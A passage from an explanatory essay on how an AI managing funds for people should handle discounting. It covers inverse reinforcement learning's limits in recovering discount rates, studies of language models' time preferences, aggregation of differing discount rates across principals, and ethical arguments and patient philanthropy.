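Suppose one person loves a trip and hates waiting, while another likes the trip a little less and hardly minds the wait. Both choose the trip in one year, and the values they compare are the same, so the standard model predicts that they will also make mistakes equally often. An AI that saw this choice a thousand times could not tell which of the two people was making it.

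But Anna and Ben want different things from a fund that grows at 20%. If the AI postpones the trip for another year to make it 20% better, Ben gains and Anna loses.

The AI could tell them apart by offering the same trip in two years instead of one, because Anna would then choose the concert and Ben would still choose the trip. This works only if the trip is worth as much to them in the second year as in the first. If Anna expects to enjoy travelling less by then, or to have friends to travel with, her choice reflects that as well as her discounting. The AI therefore has to assume something about how rewards change over time, and in everyday choices the delay is rarely the only difference between the options.

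Even if the AI knew the discount rate exactly, it could not fully recover the reward function. Suppose a learned reward function adds 100 units when someone starts a one-year job abroad and subtracts 110 when the job ends. At a discount rate of 10% the two amounts cancel, so the person behaves the same way with or without them. Computer scientists call such additions potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general theorem that behaviour determines rewards only up to potential shaping, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

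The additions cancel out and do no harm as long as the AI plans with the same discount rate in the same environment. If it uses a different rate, they no longer cancel.

### Getting the rate slightly wrong

Suppose the learner assumed a rate of 10% in the example of the job abroad, but the AI then plans with the person's true rate of 9%. The two amounts now add up to a loss of about 0.9 units. This loss is small, but the person's behaviour doesn't limit how large these amounts can be. Adding 100,000 and subtracting 110,000 would have fitted the record equally well, and at 9% this gives a loss of 917 units, which could outweigh everything the person cares about.

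Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if the learner's discount factor differs even slightly from the person's, no guarantee can keep the error in the learned reward function below 0.5. They measure error as the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all possible ways of acting identically. The result covers all the standard models of behaviour and any environment in which actions make some difference.

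They describe reward functions at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated. Their formula puts the angle between the two at 60 degrees, where 90 would mean unrelated and 180 opposite. An AI that pursued the learned goals would still tend to serve the person's real ones, but could serve them badly.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so a typical reward function might mislead the learner less. Skalse and Abate suggest that a designer might avoid the problem by limiting which reward functions the learner considers, as long as the true one is included. For example, ruling out jobs worth 100,000 units at the start and minus 110,000 at the end would prevent the extreme error above. They also note that a wrong assumption about how randomly people choose doesn't cause comparable damage, so the discount rate needs particular care.

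Freeman's design would have restricted the possibilities by favouring simple explanations. But Skalse and Abate mention a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that a preference for simplicity isn't enough to learn from a single set of behaviour both what people want and how they depart from rational choice. Freeman's AI would need further assumptions about people to separate the two.

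### People who give in to temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) tried to supply some of those assumptions in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their program allows for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. It distinguishes naive planners, who expect to keep to today's plan but then give in to temptation, from sophisticated planners, who foresee the temptation and plan around it.

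In their example, Alice and Beth walk through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A program that assumed a constant discount rate would have trouble explaining both walks, since Alice's route is inefficient whichever place she prefers and Beth's detour seems to gain her nothing.

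Evans and colleagues' program starts with a range of possible values for each restaurant, the strength of discounting and the amount of randomness, then calculates how well each combination explains the observed walks. In one test, someone went to the donut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A version without time-inconsistency inferred that the person preferred donuts and attributed the detour to a random mistake.

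When 50 people judged the same three walks, 54% of them also thought that the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result is barely distinguishable from an even split. The agreement also shows only that the program reasons somewhat like human observers, who may be wrong too.

The program could not infer how strongly Beth discounts separately from how much she values the café. Her detour makes most sense if the two are in balance. If the café were worth little to her, she would go straight to the donut shop, and if it were worth a great deal, she could walk past the shop without going in. Many combinations of the two fit this description because, as with Anna and Ben, a stronger preference can make up for stronger discounting.

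### When discounting is not exponential

The way people plan adds a further ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. Joining has a utility of −1 now, exercising has a utility of −16 in the next period, and the benefits have a utility of 30 in the period after that. A hyperbolic discounter weights these by 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the whole plan looks worthwhile, at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once the person has joined, exercise has a weight of 1 and the benefits have a weight of 1/2. Exercising is then worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person would rather go home.

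A naive person buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute person, who joins and exercises as planned. All three have the same rewards and the same discount function, so an AI that knew both still couldn't predict what the person would do.

They then ask whether a designer could infer rewards from the behaviour of people who discount in one way and use them in a machine that discounts in another. A designer might want this because constant-rate discounting avoids preference reversals. They prove that the behaviour doesn't contain enough information, even if the designer has unlimited data and knows exactly how the people discount. If the two discount functions treat the first step of delay differently, in nearly every environment another reward function explains the people's behaviour equally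 well but would make the machine act differently. If the functions agree on the first step and differ later, the problem still arises in some environments.

Their proofs cover tasks that end after a limited number of steps, so they do not directly apply to a fund with no end date. They also do not show what happens when the designer is wrong about how people discount, which is likely given how much the measured rates vary.

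*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to reduce such errors. Designers can build more detail into their models of people, as Evans and colleagues did, or have the machine learn those models from data as well. The second approach faces the obstacle Armstrong and Mindermann found, unless the designer adds information from elsewhere. Surveys could provide some. If people say how they would trade off a benefit at several dates, the AI can use their answers to narrow down the discount rates it considers when explaining their behaviour.

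### What language models choose

An AI built on a language model may already have time preferences before anyone tries to teach it those of its principals. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. They fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to each model's answers. The hyperbolic curve closely matched the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In larger models, the hyperbolic curve tended to fit better and the exponential curve worse.

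Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of a curve alone doesn't establish that, because a hyperbola can fall very steeply at first. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolic curves to choices over sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to fifty years, and found that all the models it tested discounted more steeply than people do.

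More recent results cast doubt on whether many models have a stable discount function. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, with the larger sum at about $25, $55 or $85. For most models, the fitted results did not show the expected pattern of waiting more often for larger rewards and less often when the delay was longer. Some models that reason at length before they answer did no better. Two of the weakest, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, are small models, so the contrast with GPT-4o may be partly due to size.

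A model's explanations of its choices are not reliable evidence either. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an explanation, apparently by a model, of a series of choices between a few cents in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The model took 17 cents in one week over the later 20 cents, but chose to wait when the early sum fell to 16 cents. The explanation called this a common pattern and mentioned hyperbolic discounting. But a single switch between two fixed dates fits exponential discounting just as well, and telling the two apart requires comparing choices across different delays. The switch implies a money discount rate of between about 1,600% and 4,700% a year, similar to the rates people show over a few days. The model may be repeating what it has read about human psychology.

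### From answers to actions

Ruggeri and colleagues could cite evidence that people's hypothetical choices resemble their real ones, but that evidence does not carry over to language models. A model asked about $1,000 has no use for the money, and it may answer as a typical person or a financial adviser would. If the same model managed a fund, it would have its principals' instructions and could calculate returns, and either might affect its decisions more than the preferences in its survey answers.

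*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) defends forced choices between two dated rewards on the grounds that they separate preference from effort, attention and planning. That separation makes them useful for studying how a model represents time, but a poor guide to an agent that works for years and has to plan. A model with a hyperbolic curve might be naive, sophisticated or resolute, and the curve does not show which. According to the paper, researchers also have to check whether a fitted curve is stable across contexts.

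A closer test would give an agent a simulated fund, let it decide every year whether to pay out, and record when the principals receive anything. Small differences in a model's answers could matter a great deal over so many decisions. Suppose one model waits 95% of the time and another 99%, and each pays out the whole fund the first time it chooses to spend. A short survey would hardly distinguish them, but if each year's choice is independent, the first has about an 8% chance of having paid nothing after fifty years, and the second has about a 61% chance.

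## Whose discount rate, when the principals differ?

Even if an AI knew exactly how each of its principals discounts, it would still have to weigh their wishes against each other when their rates differ. The obvious method is to discount each person's utility at that person's own rate and average the results. This treats everyone alike, but the average does not behave like exponential discounting at any single rate.

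### Two people and one fund

Iris discounts at 20% a year and Paul at 2%, both compounded continuously. An AI gives them equal weight and manages a $100 fund that earns 5%. It will spend the fund on something they share, such as a garden, and each dollar spent gives each of them one unit of utility. The table shows how the AI values the future on the first day.

| Years ahead | Iris's weight | Paul's weight | Average weight | Combined discount rate | Score from spending the fund then |
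|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11% | 100 |
| 1 | 0.819 | 0.980 | 0.899 | 10.2% | 95 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.819 | 0.477 | 4.6% | 79 |
| 25 | 0.007 | 0.607 | 0.307 | 2.2% | 107 |
| 50 | 0.00005 | 0.368 | 0.184 | 2.0% | 224 |

The combined rate is the rate at which the average weight is falling. It is an average of Iris's 20% and Paul's 2%, in proportion to the weight each has left. On the first day they count equally, so the combined rate is 11%. Iris's weight falls much faster than Paul's, and after ten years she accounts for 14% of the total. After fifty years she accounts for about 0.01%, and the AI discounts any further delay almost exactly as Paul does.

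For roughly the first nine years, the combined rate is above the 5% return, so each further year of delay lowers the score. The rate then falls below the return, and the score rises without limit. Waiting up to 22 years is worse than spending today, but waiting 23 years or more is better. The AI therefore has no best date to spend, even though the average of its principals' rates is more than twice the return.

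If Paul has less weight, a wait must be longer to beat spending today, but long enough waits still do. If he had 1% of the weight and Iris 99%, the AI would still prefer any wait of more than about 154 years to spending today. With linear utility, one principal whose discount rate is below the return is enough to bring back endless deferral.

### Averaging again at a later date

On the first day, the AI scores spending in year 21 about 2.6% above spending in year 20. Suppose that in year 20 it averages again and gives both people's current utility full weight, so Iris again has half of the total. Waiting one more year now lowers the score by more than 5%, so the AI prefers year 20 to year 21. Neither principal has changed their mind. Iris preferred year 20 all along, and Paul preferred year 21.

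An AI that assumes it will carry out its latest plan never spends, because at every date some distant year scores higher than the present. An AI that correctly predicts its own choices spends everything on the first day. It expects that if it waited, it would spend the next year, which scores only 95, less than spending immediately. But by the same first-day measure, a binding promise to spend in year 50 would have scored 224.

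### Larger groups

With more people, the combined rate falls more smoothly. In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) built a numerical example from a survey of 2,160 economists. He found that even if each believes in a constant rate, the wide spread of their opinions makes society's effective rate decline significantly over time. If discount rates follow a gamma distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, the combined rate after t years is m/(1 + s²t/m). With a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3%, it falls to about 1.2% after a century.

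The survey asked economists which real interest rate people should use, so the answers are opinions about a money discount rate, not measurements of anyone's impatience. A designer who set ρ to the average answer would risk counting growth twice. Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, reports that Britain, France and Norway use Weitzman's method to evaluate long-term policies. He objects that no standard social preference supports the method in general. His objection concerns uncertain future interest rates, which don't affect the arithmetic for Iris and Paul.

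Iris and Paul share a garden, but many benefits go to only one person. In *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005) study a group that divides its income among its members. They assume that members can commit to a plan on the first day and that the division is efficient, meaning nobody could gain without somebody else losing. The group's discount rate is then a weighted mean of the members' rates. Members who tolerate changes in their consumption more easily get more weight, because their consumption changes more when the group shifts income between dates.

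Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that the group's discount rate declines over time if people tolerate changes in consumption better as they grow richer, which is the usual assumption. Impatient members consume mostly early and patient members mostly late, so a project that pays off in forty years mainly benefits the patient members. The group should therefore discount it at close to their rate. When utility is nearly linear, the decline is abrupt. With one member at 20% and another at 5%, the group's rate stays near 20% for about nine years and then drops to nearly 5%.

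For Iris and Paul, with logarithmic utility and equal weights, the formula gives the same combined rates as the table. Iris receives half of the spending at the start, 14% after ten years and almost nothing after fifty. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021), a review of this research, says informally that under any efficient plan, everybody but the most patient person eventually starves. In theory a tiny difference in patience is enough, though the effect may take a very long time to matter. If Iris discounted at 2.1% and Paul at 2%, her consumption would take about 690 years to fall to half of his.

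### Why not use the average rate?

A designer could prevent the reversals by giving the AI a constant rate of 11%, but the AI would then refuse some changes that both principals want. Suppose a change to the plan gives both principals 2 more units of utility now, 10 fewer in year 10 and 15 more in year 30. Iris gains 0.68 at her own discount rate, because she cares mostly about the 2 units now. Paul gains 2.04 at his, because the 15 units are still worth a lot to him. At 11%, the AI calculates a loss of 0.78 and refuses the change.

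Any other compromise rate would have the same problem. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, study groups whose members have different constant discount rates but must share one plan. They prove that a rule for choosing the plan must be dictatorial if it is consistent over time and never goes against a preference everyone shares. The rule has to use one member's discount rate, and if no two members have the same rate, it has to follow that member's preferences entirely. With Iris as dictator, the AI would spend the fund at once, and with Paul it would wait for ever.

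The theorem, published in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), applies only when there are more than two dates. With only two, an average rate respects unanimity, because everyone agrees that more at either date is better. The conflict comes from changes like the one above, which take something from the middle of a plan and add to both ends.

Jackson and Yariv also show that averaging utilities always makes a mixed group *present-biased*, meaning more impatient about near choices than about distant ones. In one example, people's yearly discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average weight on utility t years away is then exactly 1/(1 + t), so the group discounts hyperbolically even though each person discounts exponentially.

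Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, reaches a similar result in a setting where each person can consume something different. He shows that a rule which respects unanimity, ignores the past and is consistent over time must add up people's utilities with fixed weights. If its rankings must also stay the same when every option is delayed by the same amount, everyone must have the same constant discount rate.

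Voting does not solve the problem either. The next table adds numbers to an example from Jackson and Yariv, in which three people with linear utility choose among three plans.

| Plan | Payments in years 1, 2 and 3 | Value to someone who counts only year 1 | Value to someone whose weights halve each year | Value to someone who does not discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
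| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Two of the three principals prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. An AI that adopted whichever plan won the latest vote could keep switching from A to B to C and back to A, and whoever chose the order of the votes could decide the outcome.

### What people do in the planner's place

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people make such decisions for others. Sixty participants each made 38 choices that affected the payments of a group of three. The experimenters assigned discount factors to the group's members instead of relying on their real impatience, and used coloured tokens to represent dates. A token for a later date was worth less money, especially to a member with a low discount factor.

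In one choice, the planner could give the group's members 105, 105 and 80 cents, which stood for an early reward, or 32, 144 and 80 cents, which stood for a larger reward one period later. In a companion choice, both rewards were delayed by one more period, and the payments were 21, 95 and 80 cents for the earlier reward and 6, 130 and 80 cents for the later one. The earlier reward has the higher total in the first choice (290 cents against 256), but the later reward has the higher total in the second (216 against 196). More than a third of the participants switched from the earlier reward in the first choice to the later reward in the second.

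Across all such pairs, three quarters of the planners were present-biased and only one of the sixty was consistent. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about total utility. The rest also gave some weight to equality, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that people want a planner to maximize average utility.

According to Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, these choices are weak evidence of whether the planners would abandon a plan. Nobody chose a plan, saw the group receive its first payment and then chose again. The planners' rankings changed when both rewards moved further into the future, but a planner whose rankings change in this way can still carry out every plan.

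### Weights fixed at a founding date

Millner and Heal separate three properties that are easy to confuse:

- *Time consistency* means that the plan a planner prefers today is still the one it prefers tomorrow.
- *Time invariance* means that the planner uses the same ranking at every date, with delays counted from that date.
- *Stationarity* means that, on any given day, the ranking of two plans does not change if both start later.

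Any two of stationarity, consistency, and invariance imply the third. A planner that averages the utilities of people with different discount rates cannot have stationarity, so it cannot have both consistency and invariance. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency assumes invariance. If the planner gives up invariance, it can take everyone into account and still stick to its plans.

To do this, the AI sets weights on a founding date and then multiplies each person's weight by that person's own discount factor every year. Iris and Paul start with half the weight each. After ten years Iris has 14% of the total, and in year 20 the AI still prefers spending in year 21, as it did on the first day. But this consistency does not prevent endless deferral, because with linear utility the AI keeps following the first table and never spends anything.

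With logarithmic utility, the AI has a best plan. The next table shows what Iris and Paul would receive each year if they lived on separate payments from the $100 fund. It includes two alternatives, one in which the AI keeps resetting the weights to equal and one in which it gives each person a $50 account.

| Rule | Person | Yearly payment at the start | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
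| Equal weights fixed at the founding date | Iris | $1.82 | $0.41 | $0.001 |
| | Paul | $1.82 | $2.45 | $8.15 |
| Equal weights, constantly reset | Iris | $1.82 | $2.08 | $3.60 |
| | Paul | $1.82 | $2.08 | $3.60 |
| Separate accounts of $50 | Iris | $10.00 | $2.23 | $0.006 |
| | Paul | $1.00 | $1.35 | $4.48 |

Equal weights at the founding date give Paul about 91% of the fund, even though they sound fair. The AI keeps most of the money for him because it discounts his utility in distant years much less than Iris's. To divide the fund equally, it would have to give Iris ten times Paul's weight at the start.

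Millner and Heal defend letting Iris's weight shrink. The rule ranks plans exactly as if the AI gave each person a constant weight and counted all their discounted utility from the founding date onward, including what they had already enjoyed. On this view Iris has no complaint in year 10, because she has had her share in the way she wanted it. She might answer that she cares about the present as much as ever and does not feel bound by what she wanted ten years ago. Her choices cannot show who is right, because people rank future plans the same way whether or not they count past enjoyment.

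Some evidence suggests that households behave as if the weights on their members shift over time. Millner and Heal cite a 2014 study of household consumption by Adams and colleagues, which strongly rejected a single constant discount rate for a household and found considerable support for consistent choices with changing weights.

### Separate accounts

Millner and Heal describe identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday. A planner gives them equal shares. Ada is impatient and spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner that insists on invariance sees two seventy-year-olds with unequal holdings and gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair.

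If Iris and Paul each started with $50 in an account, after ten years hers would hold about $11 and his about $67. Making the accounts equal again would take $28 from Paul. If he expected this, he would have a good reason to spend sooner, so a planner that resets the shares may also discourage saving.

A planner that leaves the accounts alone does not need to combine the two discount rates. Iris spends 20% of her account a year and Paul spends 2% of his. Together they spend 11% of the total at first, 4.6% after ten years and 2% after fifty. These percentages are the combined rates from the first table, but no ranking reverses, because each person follows a constant rate.

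Separate accounts also limit the damage from endless deferral. If the AI used linear utility, it would pay Iris her $50 on the first day, because her discount rate is above the return, and only Paul's money would remain unspent. When the two shared a fund, Paul's patience could keep Iris waiting too.

Someone still has to choose the opening balances, and discount rates do not determine which balances are fair. Accounts also do not work for benefits that people can only share. Pakhnin contrasts a meadow, which villagers can divide into plots, with a fishing ground, where the fish swim from one part to another. An AI that paid for medical research or a stable climate would need one schedule for everybody, and would again have to choose between fixed weights and reversals.

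The group of principals may also change over time. Millner and Heal imagine a nation that finds enough oil to last for generations and whose citizens disagree about how much to leave for later ones. They expect each generation to decide afresh by its own views, so that time invariance describes what happens better than time consistency does, whether or not it is right. An AI that outlived its first principals could face the same pressure to decide afresh. If it kept the original weights, it would follow the wishes of people who had died. If it reset the weights, a later generation could undo a plan for which an earlier one had made sacrifices.

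## Should a machine be as impatient as the people it serves?

An AI that copies the discount rates of the people it serves treats their impatience as a preference to respect, like a taste in food. Many philosophers and economists think impatience is closer to a mistake, at least when it leads people to give less weight to someone else's life. An AI that corrected the mistake would be more patient than the people it serves, and so more inclined to make them wait for benefits.

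### The case against discounting wellbeing

Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that giving enjoyment less weight because it is later is "ethically indefensible" and comes from a weak imagination. He still kept a discount rate in his formulas, partly because the best plan for someone who discounts depends on their rate.

The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrate the objection in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992) with someone who turns twenty-one and learns that they will soon die of cancer "because one evening Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert". At a discount rate of 1%, a benefit in Cleopatra's time would count about 700 million times as much as the same benefit today. Cowen's *Caring about the Distant Future* tabulates the trade-offs for future people. At 10%, the rate in Freeman's example, one benefit now is worth about 13,800 equal benefits a century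 from now.

Parfit grants that distance in time roughly correlates with facts that matter morally, but he thinks the correlation is too rough for a yearly percentage to stand in for them. An AI that doubts whether a benefit will arrive can assign it a lower probability, and an AI that expects later people to be richer can give each extra dollar they receive less weight. Neither adjustment requires the AI to care less about people because they are born later.

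Yudkowsky compared discounting to racial discrimination. He calculated that an AI with a 5% discount rate would let 168 people be tortured a century from now to spare one person today. Applying the same rate to the past, he wrote that anyone who really discounts at 5% should be willing to burn more than 1.2 billion people today to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600. (Yudkowsky took 5% off the weight each year. Dividing by 1.05 each year instead gives about 440 million.) He suspected that people accept discounting because it favours them and nobody from the past is around to claim priority over them.

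The economist Robin Hanson replied that nobody needs a time machine to see how little people care about the past. Many of the dead wanted later generations to remember and revere them, and the living could do that today but mostly don't. Hanson concluded that people at different times have conflicting interests and should look for deals, in which one generation invests for the next and is honoured in return. His evidence shows that people discount the past, but not that they should, and Yudkowsky's complaint was about what an AI should value.

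### Shulman's time machine

Yudkowsky credited Carl Shulman with a stranger objection, that if each year of delay lowers the weight of a benefit, each year further into the past raises it. At a 5% annual discount rate, a benefit a thousand years ago would count about 1.5 × 10^21 times as much as one today. An AI that discounted at that rate would have reason to spend everything it has on even a tiny chance of reaching the past, perhaps by searching for wormholes.

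One reader answered that an AI that understood how hopeless the search was would put its effort elsewhere. But the weight on the past keeps growing with distance, so the AI would have to rule out the distant past completely or give it a probability that shrinks faster than the weight grows. Another reader pointed out that an AI with no discounting has a similar problem, because a tiny chance of escaping the death of the universe would offer it unlimited value.

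A designer can block Shulman's case by giving every date before the AI's launch the same weight as the launch itself. This changes none of the AI's ordinary decisions, since they can't affect the past. Shulman's case is therefore a weaker objection to a practical design than to the idea that a constant discount rate describes how much people's lives matter.

### Should machines correct short-sightedness?

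A participant on LessWrong thought that copying human impatience into machines would waste the machines' main advantage. People build machines to do what they can't do well themselves, and nobody would tell a weather service to stop forecasting three months ahead because most people don't think that far. The participant complained that governments plan only as far as the next election, and thought machines could help end this.

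The comparison is flawed because predicting the future is different from caring about it. A weather computer can forecast a storm three months away for someone who cares mostly about this weekend. An AI can likewise predict the next fifty years accurately and still discount them as its principals do. The participant's opponent in the discussion made the related argument that evolution may have made people impatient for practical reasons, but the preference is still their own, just as an evolutionary explanation of love for one's children doesn't reduce that love to a mere tool.

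### One's own life and other people's

The case for a machine copying people's impatience is strongest for choices within a single person's life. Someone who would rather travel at forty than at seventy takes nothing from anybody else. In 1962 the economist Stephen Marglin defended people's time preferences against planners, and called replacing them "an authoritarian rejection of individual preferences".

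Overriding people's impatience can harm them by their own measure. Suppose a person with a utility curvature of 1.5 discounts at 10% and lives on a fund that earns 20%, compounded continuously. This person wants to spend 13.3% of the fund each year, but an AI that set the discount rate to zero would spend 6.7%. It would pay out less than the person wants for about ten years and more after that. By year 40, its payments would be about seven times as large as those the person would have chosen. The person would consider this change as bad as losing 22% of the fund.

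Cowen leaves open whether impatience about one's own life is rational, but he argues that it can't justify discounting across generations. Impatience is a dislike of waiting, and great-great-grandchildren who don't exist yet aren't waiting. He also imagines astronauts who travel near the speed of light and return millions of years from now, having hardly aged. A planner who discounts by calendar time would see almost no reason to give them enough fuel to land.

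Some argue that a government should discount the interests of future people if its voters want it to. Parfit calls this the argument from democracy. He and Cowen answer that the argument is about whether a government may overrule the majority, and that the majority could still be wrong. An AI designer faces both questions, because an AI that serves a group may have to follow the group's wishes about future people even if it could show that those wishes are unfair.

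Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, defends some discounting between generations because people have stronger duties to those closer to them. Parents may favour their children over strangers, and perhaps their grandchildren over descendants in the year 2500. If duties halved with each generation of 25 years, the discount rate would be about 2.8% a year. Cowen and Parfit argue that such a rate would depend on kinship rather than time, and that it wouldn't excuse serious harm to distant descendants. Mogensen's argument also gives no reason to discount the later years of somebody already alive.

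This suggests a compromise in which the AI respects each person's impatience within that person's life and gives equal weight to lives that begin at different dates. Overlapping generations complicate this. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that a planner who discounts future utility also disfavours young people alive today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a parent's lifetime counts about 2.1 times as much as that of a child born 25 years later.

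Removing that bias creates another, against the old. Suppose everyone discounts their own future at 3% a year, so a 25-year-old gives the year they turn 65 a weight of about 0.3. If the AI respects this and counts all lives equally, then in any given year it gives a 65-year-old's enjoyment only about 0.3 times the weight of a 25-year-old's. Eden (2023) proves more generally, in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, that under standard assumptions, caring more about the future means caring less about the elderly. An AI that rejected both biases would have to stop deferring to people's impatience about their own old age.

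### What an older self would have wanted

There is also an argument for overruling people's impatience within their own lives. The usual reason for using market interest rates in public decisions is that they reflect what people choose. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The Social Discount Rate*, reply that this rests "on faith, not on logic", because people can only make choices about the future. A woman of fifty may wish she had saved more at forty, but she can't express that wish in any choice she makes now, so market behaviour reflects only what she preferred at forty.

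A woman of forty who discounts at 10% a year gives enjoyment at fifty a weight of 0.386, compared with 1 for enjoyment at forty. When she is fifty, she gives enjoyment at fifty a weight of 1 and still gives some weight to her enjoyment at forty. A planner adds the two sets of weights together.

| Weight at fifty on enjoyment at forty | Total weight on forty | Total weight on fifty | Planner's yearly discount rate |
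|---|---|---|---|
| 2.59 | 3.59 | 1.39 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.39 | 3.7% |
| 0.386 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.39 | −3.2% |

The planner's discount rate matches the woman's own 10% only in the top row, where she values a past pleasure at 2.59 times a present one. She would need to value it that highly at fifty to agree with the ranking she held at forty. Few people seem to value the past that much. If she values a pleasure at all less as it moves further into the past, the planner should be far more patient than she ever is. Caplin and Leahy conclude that under reasonable conditions, policymakers should be more patient than private citizens.

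The argument depends on whether wishes about the past deserve any weight. A woman of fifty can wish she had saved more when she was younger at no cost to herself, because her younger self would have paid for it, but her younger self could also spend at her expense. An AI that acts only on the current wishes of the people it serves always favors the younger self.

### Patience brings the problem back

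These arguments for patience are awkward for a designer who worries about endless deferral, because without discounting, even an AI with logarithmic utility has no best plan.

A defender of discounting on LessWrong illustrated the danger of not discounting with a man who plays Go in a coffee shop forever. He gains one unit of utility for each win and loses one for each defeat. He can also spend a week taking lessons instead of playing, which loses him 50 units but turns 1% of his defeats into wins. If he doesn't discount, the first week of lessons brings an infinite gain for a finite loss, so he takes it. The same is true of every later week, so he never plays. If he discounts at 10% a year, and would normally play 120 games a week and win 60% of them, he takes lessons for about two and a half years and then goes back to the coffee shop for good.

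An AI that is even slightly more patient than the people it serves can have a reason to wait. Under the Ramsey rule, part of the market return offsets the falling value of an extra dollar as the recipients grow richer. The rest equals their own discount rate, and a small gift gains that much value by waiting. If they discount at 1%, the gift does 1% more good for each year it waits. An AI that doesn't discount would therefore keep waiting, while one that discounted at 1% would gain nothing by it. In this setting, copying the recipients' rate removes the incentive to defer, provided that the AI also counts the falling value of extra money.

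### Patient philanthropists

Some donors deliberately take a more patient view. They believe that future people matter as much as present ones and that impatient savers push up the return on investment, so a donor who can wait may do more good. These donors are the closest human counterpart to an AI that is more patient than its principals.

Trammell has modelled how such a donor should behave when somebody less patient funds the same cause. In the model, two funders with fixed budgets pay for one public good, such as medical research, and each cares about total spending, whoever provides it. If they were buying private goods, a slightly more patient funder would spend a little more slowly. With a public good, one funder's spending in a given year makes further spending that year less useful to the other. The impatient funder puts its money into the early years, so the patient funder sees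 more need later. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything until its money runs out, and the patient funder starts spending only after that.

The next table applies his formula to two funders with logarithmic utility, one with a 10% discount rate and the other with a 1% rate.

| Patient funder's share of the money at the start | Years before it spends anything |
|---|---|
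| 50% | 16 |
| 10% | 36 |
| 1% | 60 |
| 0.01% | 106 |

Even if the two funders start with equal budgets and discount at nearly the same rate, 2% and 1.9%, the patient one spends nothing for about 35 years.

The impatient funder also gains an advantage from moving first. It knows that the patient one will take over, so it spends faster than it otherwise would. In the top row of the table, the handover comes after 16 years, instead of the 24 it would take if both had to commit to their schedules at the start. Total spending falls by 59% on the day of the handover. Trammell also finds equilibria that both funders prefer, but they require promises and the threat of punishment.

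An AI more patient than its principals could end up in the patient funder's position. If the principals met their early needs from their own savings, the AI would have less reason to help them in those years. The principals might respond by spending their savings faster, since they could count on the AI's support later.

Trammell concludes that a law forcing charitable funds to pay out a minimum share each year becomes almost as harmful to a patient funder as losing its whole budget, as that funder's share of the total budget shrinks towards zero. In 2021, American senators proposed payout requirements for donor-advised funds, accounts that held almost $150 billion set aside for later giving. In Trammell's model, a patient donor has good reason to wait when others are already spending too fast, though critics of these accounts see charity withheld from people who need it. Donors also differ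 in how patient they are. In a survey of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, 44% of the 377 people who answered a question about pure time preference reported having none, and 10% reported a rate of at least 5% a year.

In an online discussion, Trammell roughly estimated how long a donor who does not discount should wait before giving. He suggested about fifty years for a donor who supports a narrow cause alongside one ordinarily impatient partner of equal size. A donor who wants to raise human consumption in general should wait perhaps a thousand years, because the fund would first have to grow to a large fraction of the world's wealth. He said such a fund would probably never grow that large, but waiting would still maximise expected welfare. He also accepted that patient philanthropy is a bad idea if pure time preference turns out to be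 ethically justified.

Inside Philanthropy (2021) reported that a new Patient Philanthropy Fund had begun with $1 million and hoped to raise $100 million. Trammell, who sat on its management committee, expected the fund to do the most good after a sharp rise in need or a fall in other funding. This gives the fund a reason to stop waiting that Freeman's AI lacks. *Some takes on patient philanthropy* objects that a large funder, if still active when an unusually good opportunity arises, can pay for it without the patient donor's help. The post also recommends faster spending on reducing the risks from AI.

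### Objections from the recipients' side

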